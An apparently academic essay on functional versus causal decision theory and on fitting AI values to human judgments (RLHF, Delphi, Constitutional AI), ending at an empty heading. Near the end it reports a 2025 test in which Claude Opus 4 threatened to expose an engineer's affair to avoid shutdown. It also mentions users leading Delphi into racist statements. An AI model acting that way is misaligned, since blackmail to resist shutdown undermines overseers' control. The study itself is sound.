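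Spohn's account gives the usual verdict in the Smoking Lesion, because the decision to smoke does not cause cancer there. If the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire. The account could have failed to separate the Smoking Lesion from Newcomb's problem, but it gives a causal reason for the difference, so it has a good deal of independent motivation.

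The weak point of Spohn's account, as he admits, is that people in Newcomb's problem may first hear about the boxes when they are standing in front of them. He suggests that they were already committed to taking one box and discover this by deliberating, much as someone who has never wondered whether polar bears live in Africa already has a view about it. But a two-boxer may deliberate and discover a commitment to taking both. Spohn says that people are committed to one box "simply by being rational", which two-boxers deny. He can reply that the commitment to one box has better effects. But people facing the boxes cannot choose which commitment they had when the predictor examined them, and a two-boxer will ask why they should not reconsider.

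Intuition helped Spohn arrive at the argument. After many years, the two-boxers' reply that the problem rewards irrationality began to sound "self-pitying" to him. That gave him a reason to look for a better account, which is the use of intuitions that DiGiovanni allows, but it didn't show him which account to accept. Poellinger, in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also defends taking one box, but replaces Spohn's model with one that adds non-causal knowledge to the causal relations, and considers it closer to Nozick's story. Since both defend taking one box, that verdict can't show which of them has the right reason for it.

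## Does functional decision theory rest on anything besides its verdicts?

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) also favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and they too need a reason beyond the verdict. Part of their reason is that people who build artificial agents have to settle in advance how those agents will decide.

### Why artificial agents?

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that good test results are not enough to make us confident in a powerful AI system, because it may meet situations its programmers never imagined. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted an exact definition of a good decision, which working systems could approximate.

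The developers of functional decision theory thought that neither evidential decision theory (EDT) nor causal decision theory (CDT) was suitable for artificial agents, partly because other people can read an artificial agent's source code. If its programmers can predict its choices with 90% accuracy, it can already face a problem like Newcomb's.

An intelligent agent that follows CDT and can reprogram itself would correct only part of its decision theory. Suppose someone is about to copy such an agent and make it play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before being copied, the agent would reprogram itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. It would not do so afterward, because changing itself would no longer change the copy.

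This leaves the agent open to a kind of blackmail. A researcher has the agent's original code and a virus that would cost the agent $150 million, and will release the virus only if the researcher can tell from the code that the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. The agent has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. But the researcher is studying the old code, and nothing the agent does now affects what that code would do. Under CDT, the agent therefore has no reason to rewrite itself.

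This argument doesn't start from an intuition about which boxes to take, but it does assume that an agent open to such blackmail is making a mistake. A defender of CDT can say that the agent is only unlucky to have enemies who exploit the way it decides.

### A list of cases

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced the new theory and argued for it mainly through cases. They claim that FDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT in the Smoking Lesion, and better than both in a case from Derek Parfit. In Parfit's case, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will rescue her only if she is going to pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. A traveller who follows CDT or EDT would see no reason to pay once in the city, so the driver leaves her to die, but one who follows FDT would pay, so he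 rescues her.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, yet some philosophers would pay the driver in the first case and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should not put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on how someone tells the story. That is reasonable, but it also weakens any support that intuition gives their own list of verdicts. They call the Smoking Lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. Different measures of success favour different theories, so the claim that FDT does better cannot easily replace the verdicts as support for the theory.

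Yudkowsky and Soares have arguments for functional decision theory besides its verdicts. Like Greene, they argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the Smoking Lesion even by the standards of causal decision theory (CDT), because a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself in advance to take one box, but not to give up smoking. They add that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends switching to another theory before a prediction is made. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence and see nothing irrational in it.

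### How FDT evaluates an act

Kocurek gives a formula that makes FDT easy to compare with the other two theories:

FDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s || δ recommends a) × U(a, s)

Here δ is the agent's decision algorithm, a function that assigns a value to each option in a decision problem and outputs the option with the highest value. The double bar means "if it were the case that". CDT agents suppose that they do *a*, while FDT agents suppose that their algorithm outputs *a*.

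In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the algorithm and based the prediction on what it would recommend. The opaque box would therefore contain the million with probability 0.99 if the algorithm recommended taking one box, and 0.01 if it recommended taking both. FDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, as EDT does.

In the Smoking Lesion, the lesion is present from birth and does not depend on what any algorithm recommends. If *c* is the agent's credence that they will get cancer, then with the earlier utilities smoking is worth 1 − 10*c* and abstaining is worth −10*c*, so FDT favours smoking whatever *c* is. FDT therefore uses the same formula to recommend both taking one box and smoking, though Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that rational agents could not consistently choose both.

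Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If they work properly, both show 7,336, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of your reasoning is like the second calculator, but a lesion isn't, because it doesn't compute your decision.

This explanation has a consequence that supporters of one-boxing may not want. William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor could succeed without modelling anyone's reasoning, for example by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT then seems to favour taking both boxes. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, suggested accepting that result. MacAskill objects that the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked. Neal's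 analysis of the problem suggests that perhaps it should have. FDT can at least produce a verdict that its supporters did not design it to produce.

MacAskill also doubts that we can draw a sharp line between predictors and lesions. The process that fills the box could be a simple gene, a person who reasons about you, or any of a series of gradual steps between them. Somewhere in that series FDT's advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

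### A dollar for the blackmailer

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain never to face a similar choice again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because if your algorithm recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably have left you alone.

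FDT's advice depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, and being ruined is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but also, by mistake, a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. Someone who would pay loses $1, and someone who would refuse loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average. FDT therefore favours refusing only if *e* is below one in a million. If the blackmailer demands $1,000 instead, the limit rises to one in a thousand.

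Defenders of FDT reply that its followers rarely receive such threats. Schwarz accepts this but asks why it matters to someone who has already received one. A commenter suggests that the person reading the threat might be only a hypothetical version of the real person, and that the hypothetical version's choice determines whether the real person receives the threat. Schwarz is certain of being real and sees no argument that the suggestion bears on rational choice. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict "from neutral premises".

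Schwarz also describes a case without threats. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. A follower of CDT would remain childless and have a much better life. Defenders answer that the comparison is unfair unless the CDT follower's father also followed CDT, in which case the CDT follower would probably never have been born. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make FDT's advice any more attractive to someone who already exists.

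### The bomb

MacAskill gives a more gruesome case. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note predicting that you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot influence anyone else.

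Someone whose algorithm recommends Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise loses nothing. Someone whose algorithm recommends Right loses $100. So even though you can see the bomb, FDT favours Left unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill considers this less plausible than even the worst recommendations of EDT or CDT. He also appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, on which you should choose the best option if you are certain what each will bring.

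Demski replies that we should judge a plan by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. Demski adds that a description of a decision problem should explain how agents get into it, and in this story nearly everyone disposed to take Left finds no bomb there. MacAskill objects that, by this standard, you should order an avocado sandwich if you once expected to prefer avocado, even after tasting both and finding that you prefer hummus. Demski answers that the best plan, judged in advance, is to order whichever you turn out to like. That answers the sandwich objection but doesn't change the advice to take Left despite the bomb.

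Another commenter noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, then your choice on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and you should take Right even on this kind of theory. To get MacAskill's result, we have to add that the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

People can find Guaranteed Payoffs compelling before they hear about the bomb case, which gives the principle some independent motivation. But it also implies that a selfish traveller shouldn't pay the driver after reaching the city, since by then she is certain that paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Anyone who thinks she should pay for selfish reasons has already rejected the principle, and the bomb case only shows how bad the consequences of rejecting it can be.

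### Supposing the impossible

These disputes assume that FDT gives definite advice. But a decision algorithm is a mathematical function, and what a function outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. If your algorithm recommends taking two boxes, it could no more have recommended taking one than 6,288 + 1,048 could have equaled 7,000. To evaluate taking one box, you must suppose that the same function recommends it. FDT therefore needs counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is impossible.

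On the usual semantics, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "If A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever C is. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. On this semantics, it is true that if he had done it, people would have been surprised, but it is also true that if he had done it, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

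This would leave FDT unable to give advice. Suppose your algorithm in fact recommends two boxes. It would then be true that if it recommended one box, the opaque box would contain the million. It would also be true that in that case the box would be empty and, as Schwarz adds, that it would contain a round square. You could not use these conditionals to compare your options.

Mathematicians seem to reason this way in proofs like Euclid's, where they accept that a contradiction would follow if there were a largest prime. According to Huang and Wen, Timothy Williamson defends the usual semantics for its logical strength. His argument that our heuristic for "if" is inconsistent also makes it harder to reject this semantics just because some counterpossibles seem false.

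Schwarz also worries about the probabilities. While you suppose that your algorithm recommends one box, you presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the algorithm recommends two. If you are certain of everything that follows from your certainties, you give probability 1 both to its recommending one box and to its recommending two. But the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1, so these numbers cannot serve as the weights in an expected utility.

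Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is false. The example therefore suggests a different question, which is what you would expect if you learned that your algorithm recommends one box. Ordinary conditional probability can answer that, provided you do not already know what the algorithm recommends.

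In a 2026 essay also called *Functional Decision Theory*, subtitled "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong", the blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects that this solution turns FDT into a kind of EDT. If you learned that your algorithm recommends smoking, you would think it more likely that you have the lesion, so FDT would recommend abstaining. To avoid this, FDT could count only what you would learn about other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. But suppose the lesion is harmless, and some algorithm checks for it and damages the health of anyone who has it. FDT would still recommend abstaining, even though smoking does no harm.

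### Worlds where arithmetic fails

One repair still looks at similar worlds but includes impossible ones. Daniel Nolan proposed this in 1997, with the condition that every possible world is more like ours than any impossible world. Huang and Wen distinguish two kinds of impossible world. In the first, a deep truth about the nature of things fails but classical logic still holds. If gold had atomic number 50 instead of 79, for instance, we could still reason about it in the ordinary way, and they think it would still be a metal. In the second, logic itself fails, and the truth of each sentence is stipulated. The stronger of their two systems always provides at least one world to look at, so an impossible supposition no longer makes everything true.

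These ideas have motivation independent of FDT, since people who have never heard of it can want to reason about gold. But the semantics does not determine which impossible worlds are relevant to a decision. A supporter of FDT needs worlds in which the algorithm's output and the prediction both differ, while a two-boxer could choose worlds in which only the output differs. If theorists select the worlds by asking which ones favour one-boxing, the semantics is guaranteed to yield that verdict and so doesn't support it.

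MacAskill suspects that searching for the most similar world with different arithmetic would give bad results. The laws of physics depend on mathematics, so such a world might have no atoms, and therefore no boxes. He calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

### Arrows from a function

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to avoid possible worlds. Judea Pearl represents causes with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find an act's effects, we set its value directly, follow the arrows out of it and leave everything else unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares add a node for the output of the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to both the act and the prediction. In the Smoking Lesion, an arrow runs to the act but none runs to the cancer. Setting the node to "one box" therefore changes the prediction, while setting it to "smoke"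 doesn't affect the cancer.

This also answers Schwarz's worry about probabilities, as long as the graph leaves out the arithmetic that fixes the function's output. The output is then just a variable with two possible values. Kocurek also cites philosophers who use similar models outside decision theory, to study explanation in mathematics.

Each arrow needs to be justified. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows through observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows that start from a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. When a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, the arrow can be justified without mentioning money or boxes, because the same program with the same input gives the same output. The arrow is much harder to justify when the predictor uses a different program that usually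 gets the same answer. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether that program's output would be different if the agent's were. If he is right, the independent support for FDT covers exact copies and little else.

Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs bring them the most utility. That could work well in practice, but it brings back the dispute about how to measure success.

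### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek proposes that when we suppose something impossible, we reinterpret our words. An intuitionist may be less than certain of "A or not A", but a theorist who describes the intuitionist using classical logic still gives that sentence probability 1, because the theorist means something different by "not". The probability axioms hold for sentences as the theorist interprets them, even when the agent's beliefs look incoherent. Likewise, someone can suppose "A and not A" by giving "not" a meaning on which this could be true, while the contradiction in its classical sense keeps probability 0.

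This is an elegant answer to Schwarz's worry. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak also worked out the approach for conditionals about logic in general, so it was not designed to favour taking one box. But words can be reinterpreted in very many ways. Kocurek allows only reinterpretations that are reasonable in context, and admits that in a sense the original problem lingers. The predictor's forecast changes along with your output on one reinterpretation but not on another.

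Copeland's objection to how relevant logic interprets "not" also seems to apply here. If we make "my algorithm recommends one box" true by changing its meaning, we learn what would hold if the sentence meant something else. It is not obvious why that should matter to someone who wants the million dollars.

### A different algorithm

The simplest repair is to deny that FDT needs impossible suppositions. "The agent's algorithm" can work like "the winner of the election", which might have referred to someone else. You suppose that you had a different algorithm that recommends taking one box, which is possible. Schwarz and Kocurek both suggest this reading, and Kocurek argues that FDT still favours taking one box, smoking and staying in Damascus.

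This reading is also reasonable because most people do not know which algorithm they follow, and their expectations should reflect that uncertainty. But an artificial agent that can read its own source code may be certain which function it runs and hold that function fixed while imagining different outputs, which again means supposing something impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of this kind and rejected it. They argue that the predictor has studied your actual function, so imagining that you use a different one doesn't change the prediction unless you also imagine the predictor treating the old function as if it behaved like the new one. This argument seems to overlook that if you had always used a different function, the predictor would have studied that one instead.

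Their objection is stronger when nothing connects the two parties. Suppose engineers in distant countries independently wrote the same program, and the two agents now face each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If your agent had run a different program, the other would still have run the original one. On the contingent reading, your agent therefore has no reason to cooperate, though Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the calculators for this sort of case. The reading gives FDT a clear meaning but removes some of its most distinctive advice. It also brings FDT close to Justin Fisher's earlier "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which Schwarz criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for not mentioning.

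### Is an agent its algorithm?

A supporter can keep the advice to cooperate by saying that an agent is an algorithm rather than a particular body or machine. Two machines running the same program are then one agent in two places, and that agent's decision determines what both machines do.

Leading to cooperation would be a bad reason, on its own, to adopt functional decision theory. Suppose a "genetic decision theory" defined an agent as a set of genes. Identical twins would then count as one agent and should both stay silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody would take this result as evidence that people are their genes.

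One reply is that identical twins often choose differently, while two machines running the same program on the same input do not. This is an advantage, and anyone can check it without having a view about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But causal decision theorists can also predict that the two machines will match. They deny that predicting the other machine's choice amounts to making it, and the matching outputs do not show whether it does.

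It may also be unclear which algorithm a machine is running. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if its meaning is reversed. MacAskill thinks the answer depends on how the sign is interpreted. On many accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once, so part of the US economy might happen to run the same algorithm as you. Under functional decision theory, you would then have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice.

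A reader of Bentham's Bulldog replied that David Chalmers's account of computation plausibly gives a principled test for when two systems run the same algorithm, and that the two calculators do run the same one, with different labels. Such an account would be useful to FDT because philosophers of mind developed it for their own purposes. But it would not show that an agent is the algorithm rather than one of the systems running it.

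### A theory of commitments

The disagreement about blackmail may persist because the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes the rule that defines winning at chess, checkmating the king, from advice such as "Don't bring your queen out too early." CDT and EDT are meant to define the right act, while the arguments for FDT are mostly about which way of deciding serves an agent best over its lifetime. MacAskill therefore thinks FDT is "not playing the same game".

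MacAskill would use CDT to decide both which act is right and what kind of person it is best to be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, confessing can be the right act even if it is best to be the kind of person who stays silent, for example because other people can tell what kind of person you are. Similarly, it may be best to become someone who refuses blackmailers, even though paying would be the better act once the threat arrives.

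Some people sympathetic to FDT have gone further and proposed treating it as a theory of commitment. On this reading, you should do whatever it would have been best to commit to earlier. Before the predictor in the bomb case runs the simulation, committing to Left saves you $100 at a risk of one in a trillion trillion, and a follower of CDT might well accept that. This reading is well motivated, since CDT itself explains why such commitments are worth making. Someone who adopts it can also agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational once the bomb is there, and still think it was sensible to become a person who would take it.

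Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this division. They present FDT as a theory of rational choice, and reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the best theory would endorse. CDT also doesn't support every commitment they want. By causal reasoning, the agent gains nothing from committing now to refuse if the researcher already has its original code. Someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has filled the boxes is in the same position. FDT's advice that they act as if they had committed in time therefore needs a reason that CDT cannot provide, such as the claim that they are the algorithm the predictor examined.

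## Should an AI's values be fitted to people's judgments?

An artificial agent needs values as well as a decision theory, because it cannot calculate expected utility until someone supplies the utilities. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so developers often show people examples of an AI system's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a value specification to the answers. A value specification is a statement or learned model of what the system should aim at or respect. Each answer is a verdict about one case, so developers, like decision theorists, face the question of what a good fit to such verdicts justifies.

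### From comparisons to rewards

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a language model's answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

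To get from rankings to rewards, developers need an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define as choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If *r*(A) is the reward for answer A, this gives:

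P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

The probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 88 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the best fit puts A's reward about 2 above B's.

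Very different rewards can fit the same choices. Suppose developers are training a system to give advice in emergencies. One reward function subtracts 0.5 for every death. Another does the same, but also subtracts 4 for each person the plan kills as a means of saving others. The developers have collected only the first two comparisons in this table:

| Comparison | First function | Second function |
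|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley, or let five people die | 88% divert | 88% divert |
| Warn everyone in time, or divert the trolley | 62% warn | 62% warn |
| New case: shove a man in front of the trolley, or let five people die | 88% shove | 12% shove |

The two functions predict the same answers to the first two questions, so asking another million people those questions would not help the developers choose between them. Asking about the shove would help, but only if they think to ask, and their data may be missing other features too. They could have predicted the new answers if they had known *why* people approve of diverting the trolley.

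*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes preferences mainly for leaving out people's reasons. A ranking can show that someone puts their career before their relationships, but not whether they do so because of ambition or social pressure. It can show that they keep scrolling through a website, but not whether they value what they find there or are addicted to it.

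### Telling values from mistakes

The formula treats people's mistakes as random noise. Suppose 88% of raters prefer a confident but false answer to a true one because they share a misconception. The best fit then gives the false answer a reward about 2 higher than the true one, and collecting more ratings only makes the developers more certain of this result.

A better system might learn which mistakes people make as well as what they value, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it would need more information than people's behaviour to do so. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

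For example, a gambler who always bets on black after a run of reds could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the gambler values | How the gambler chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | Sensibly, except for believing that black is now more likely |
| Betting on black after a run of reds | Perfectly |
| Not betting on black after a run of reds | By always doing the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing | By reflex |

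All four descriptions predict the same bets, so watching the gambler for longer cannot show which one is right. A system that acts on the wrong one could do a lot of harm.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler descriptions favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. The last three descriptions need little more than a record of what the gambler does, while the first must also specify the fallacy, when the gambler commits it and how strongly it affects them. Any sensible description also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person has the reverse values and always acts against them.

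This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem. It depends on which programming language we use to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible descriptions are complex. Part of their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they did in Slovic and Tversky's experiment on Allais's choices. A system that watched Savage make those choices could have inferred either that he valued a guarantee or that he had made an error.

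People learn a lot about each other's values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine to learn people's values too, and mention one early attempt. It first assumes that a person is noisily rational, then adjusts the planner to fit the person's systematic errors.

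Other methods also add assumptions. Some economists, for instance, disregard choices that people make under the influence of addiction. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which influences to disregard, and that this can't be determined from the choices alone. So a value specification learned from behaviour always depends partly on a view about rationality that wasn't learned from that behaviour.

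### A machine trained on moral verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built the AI system Delphi to test how far a machine can get by learning from moral verdicts. They trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, described the work in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and published a revised account in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Given a short description of an act, Delphi returns a judgment. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

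The researchers tested Delphi on some of the judgments they had kept out of its training data, and it agreed with 92.8% of them. The general-purpose models GPT-3 and GPT-4, without special training or examples, agreed with 60.2% and 79.5%. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples.

Delphi did less well after its public release, when it received more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and its website had a disclaimer within days. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers say that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts, for example by treating being in a hurry as an excuse for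 running a red light.

Delphi could score highly and still fail in these ways because its test cases came from the same collection as its training cases, while the public asked about whatever they liked. The score also measures agreement with the people who supplied the judgments, mostly educated, white Americans. If they share a prejudice, Delphi scores higher by learning it. Delphi is close to the system Williamson imagined, which predicts people's answers to thought experiments without showing which answers are true.

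Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They present Delphi as a description of certain people's judgments and do not necessarily endorse them. They still see two advantages in starting from cases. General rules are hard for a machine to apply and often conflict, as "Don't lie" and "Don't hurt the people you love" do when a lie would spare a partner's feelings. Learning from many people's verdicts also leaves less room for the researchers' own values, though the researchers chose the sources of the cases and judgments.

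Delphi's developers compare their method to Rawls's 1951 procedure for finding patterns in people's moral judgments. They say Delphi leaves out the other half of reflective equilibrium, in which people use principles to correct their judgments, and they tried two ways of adding principles to it.

### Does training on principles amount to reflective equilibrium?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method called Constitutional AI that starts from a written list of principles, the constitution. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI system compares answers by the same principles, instead of human raters doing so.

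Brophy argues that training of this kind, taken as a whole, closely resembles wide reflective equilibrium:

| Wide reflective equilibrium | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | Raw text from the internet and books |
| Considered judgments | Human rankings, selected examples, first drafts of a constitution |
| Principles | The constitution, the aims of reward models, the trained model's own tendencies |
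| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, but also constitutions and reward models |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of feedback and training |

The comparison is helpful but very flexible, since a constitution appears in three different rows. Background theories are supposed to give principles independent support, which a constitution cannot give to its own principles. To find out whether those principles are good, developers have to look to the ethics, law and science in the background theories row.

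The more important question is whether training involves any mutual adjustment between theory and judgments. Fitting a reward model resembles revising a theory to fit judgments, since the rewards are adjusted to match people's verdicts. Constitutional AI adjusts the model's answers to match a set of principles, which is more like revising judgments to fit a theory. A company can use both methods without ever treating a conflict between people's verdicts and a principle as a reason to revise the principle.

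Brophy partly agrees. He notes that a fixed constitution leaves out two-way revision, and that the designers do any real reflecting, since a language model has no moral commitments to reconsider. He thinks deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave bring training closer to the ideal. In one such test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy thinks the model had lost equilibrium and that developers should restore it.

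But training the model not to blackmail people changes the model and leaves the principle against harming people as it was, because nobody thought the case cast doubt on that principle. Suppose instead a model refuses to warn someone of a threat to their life because a principle forbids revealing private information. If the developers respond by amending the principle, they are doing what Rawls described.

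Brophy suggests that models could also help by reviewing their earlier judgments or by debating models trained on other moral views. They might well find conflicts that people missed. But a model trained to agree with a principle is not a good judge of whether to keep it. And even a company that revised both its principles and its judgments could reach equilibrium from bad starting judgments, as Kelly and McGrath warned.

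### What written values can add

Unlike a ranking, a written specification can include reasons. Edelman and colleagues still criticize constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They call this approach "values-as-text" because it uses ordinary language without any account of what a value is or how values support each other. They argue that vague principles fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them.

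One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. The developers could add an exception for this case and another after the next complaint, much as philosophers kept adding conditions to the definition of knowledge. Or they could write down why the rule exists. If slurs are forbidden because they demean people, a moderator that understands this can recognize that someone who proudly uses the word for themselves is doing something different, even if nobody has mentioned such cases.

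A model given reasons for its rules may learn to repeat the reasons but still respond to the wording of the rules. Developers can test for this with new cases in which a rule's reason and its wording support different answers. Including a reason also lets critics dispute the reason as well as the verdict, which makes it easier to discover that the rule was a mistake.

The difference between people's preferences and their reasons is clearest when groups disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's safety. Preference rankings record only that the groups want different things. If the groups give their reasons, each can ask whether a particular restriction would hide the truth or make anyone safer, and they may find a policy both can accept.

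### The specification trap

Some critics think the trouble lies in fixing a value specification at all, however developers arrive at it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, combines three problems:

1. Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to value.
2. Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no set of weights for them is correct.
3. An AI system changes the world it works in, and with it the meaning of the words in its specification.

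Consent illustrates the third problem. Developers may train an assistant to get a user's approval before doing anything important, and define consent as that approval. As the assistant becomes part of the user's life and learns to build emotional rapport, the user may start approving things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets approval every time, but it is no longer clear that the user is choosing freely, and the specification does not distinguish approval from free choice.

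Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine each other. For example, a system could keep liberty and equality as separate goals instead of adding them up, but it must eventually choose one action, so it still has to weight the goals, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. If it learns its goals from behaviour, the first problem returns, and its goals may become outdated as the world changes. The trap applies only when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. Spizzirri therefore accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people supervise, and aims the argument at more autonomous systems.

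The example about consent is convincing, but the second problem may be less serious than it looks. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music can choose either without going against their values. An AI system could likewise pick any option that is not clearly worse than another. Spizzirri calls this abandoning the claim to alignment, which seems too strong if people with the same values would have to choose this way too.

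Spizzirri also cites evidence that AI agents pursue bad goals more often when acting on their own than in supervised tests. This is worrying, but it does not show that the agents' specifications are out of date. When Claude resorted to blackmail, it broke the principles it was trained on, which correctly ruled out blackmail.

The alternative is a specification that keeps changing. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process. But some changes would make a system worse, and developers need a way to recognise them. Woods raised the same difficulty for logic. A system that could freely revise its values might bring them into line with whatever it already does. Spizzirri leaves it open whether anyone can build a system that develops its values well.

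### Agreement on a procedure

If people cannot agree on the verdicts, they might still agree on a fair way to settle their disagreements. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, describes alignment as a problem of justified government. People's preferences are evidence about what an AI system should do, but not the final standard, because a majority might support a discriminatory policy. Edelman and colleagues also mention models of moral reasoning based on what people could agree to, though they admit the approaches they favour are still mostly theoretical.

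Neuman starts from Rawls's best-known procedure, the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Real people can't forget who they are, but a language model has no class, race or childhood of its own and has learned from the writing of many kinds of people, so Neuman suggests it might offer a "view from everywhere". He cautions that a model may only repeat the most common opinions in its training data, or the moderate tone that raters reward, and that a single moderate answer can hide that people hold several incompatible views.

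Even a perfectly fair procedure needs a decision theory. Suppose people who do not know their place in society must choose between two policies. Under the first, two thirds of people have a utility of 10 and the rest have 1. Under the second, everyone has 6.

| Rule for choosing | First policy | Second policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 7 | 6 | First |
| Buchak's theory, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 5 | 6 | Second |
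| Rawls's priority for the worst off | 1 | 6 | Second |

The economist John Harsanyi used expected utility in this way and concluded that society should maximise average welfare, but Rawls rejected that conclusion. The procedure is fair under all three rules because nobody in this situation knows enough to favour themselves, but it does not determine which policy we should adopt. People who disagree about Allais's choices may disagree here for the same reasons.

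Appealing to procedure also relies on intuitions, because people have to judge which procedures are fair. It may still be an improvement, because two people who disagree about a policy can often agree that neither should decide it alone.

### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

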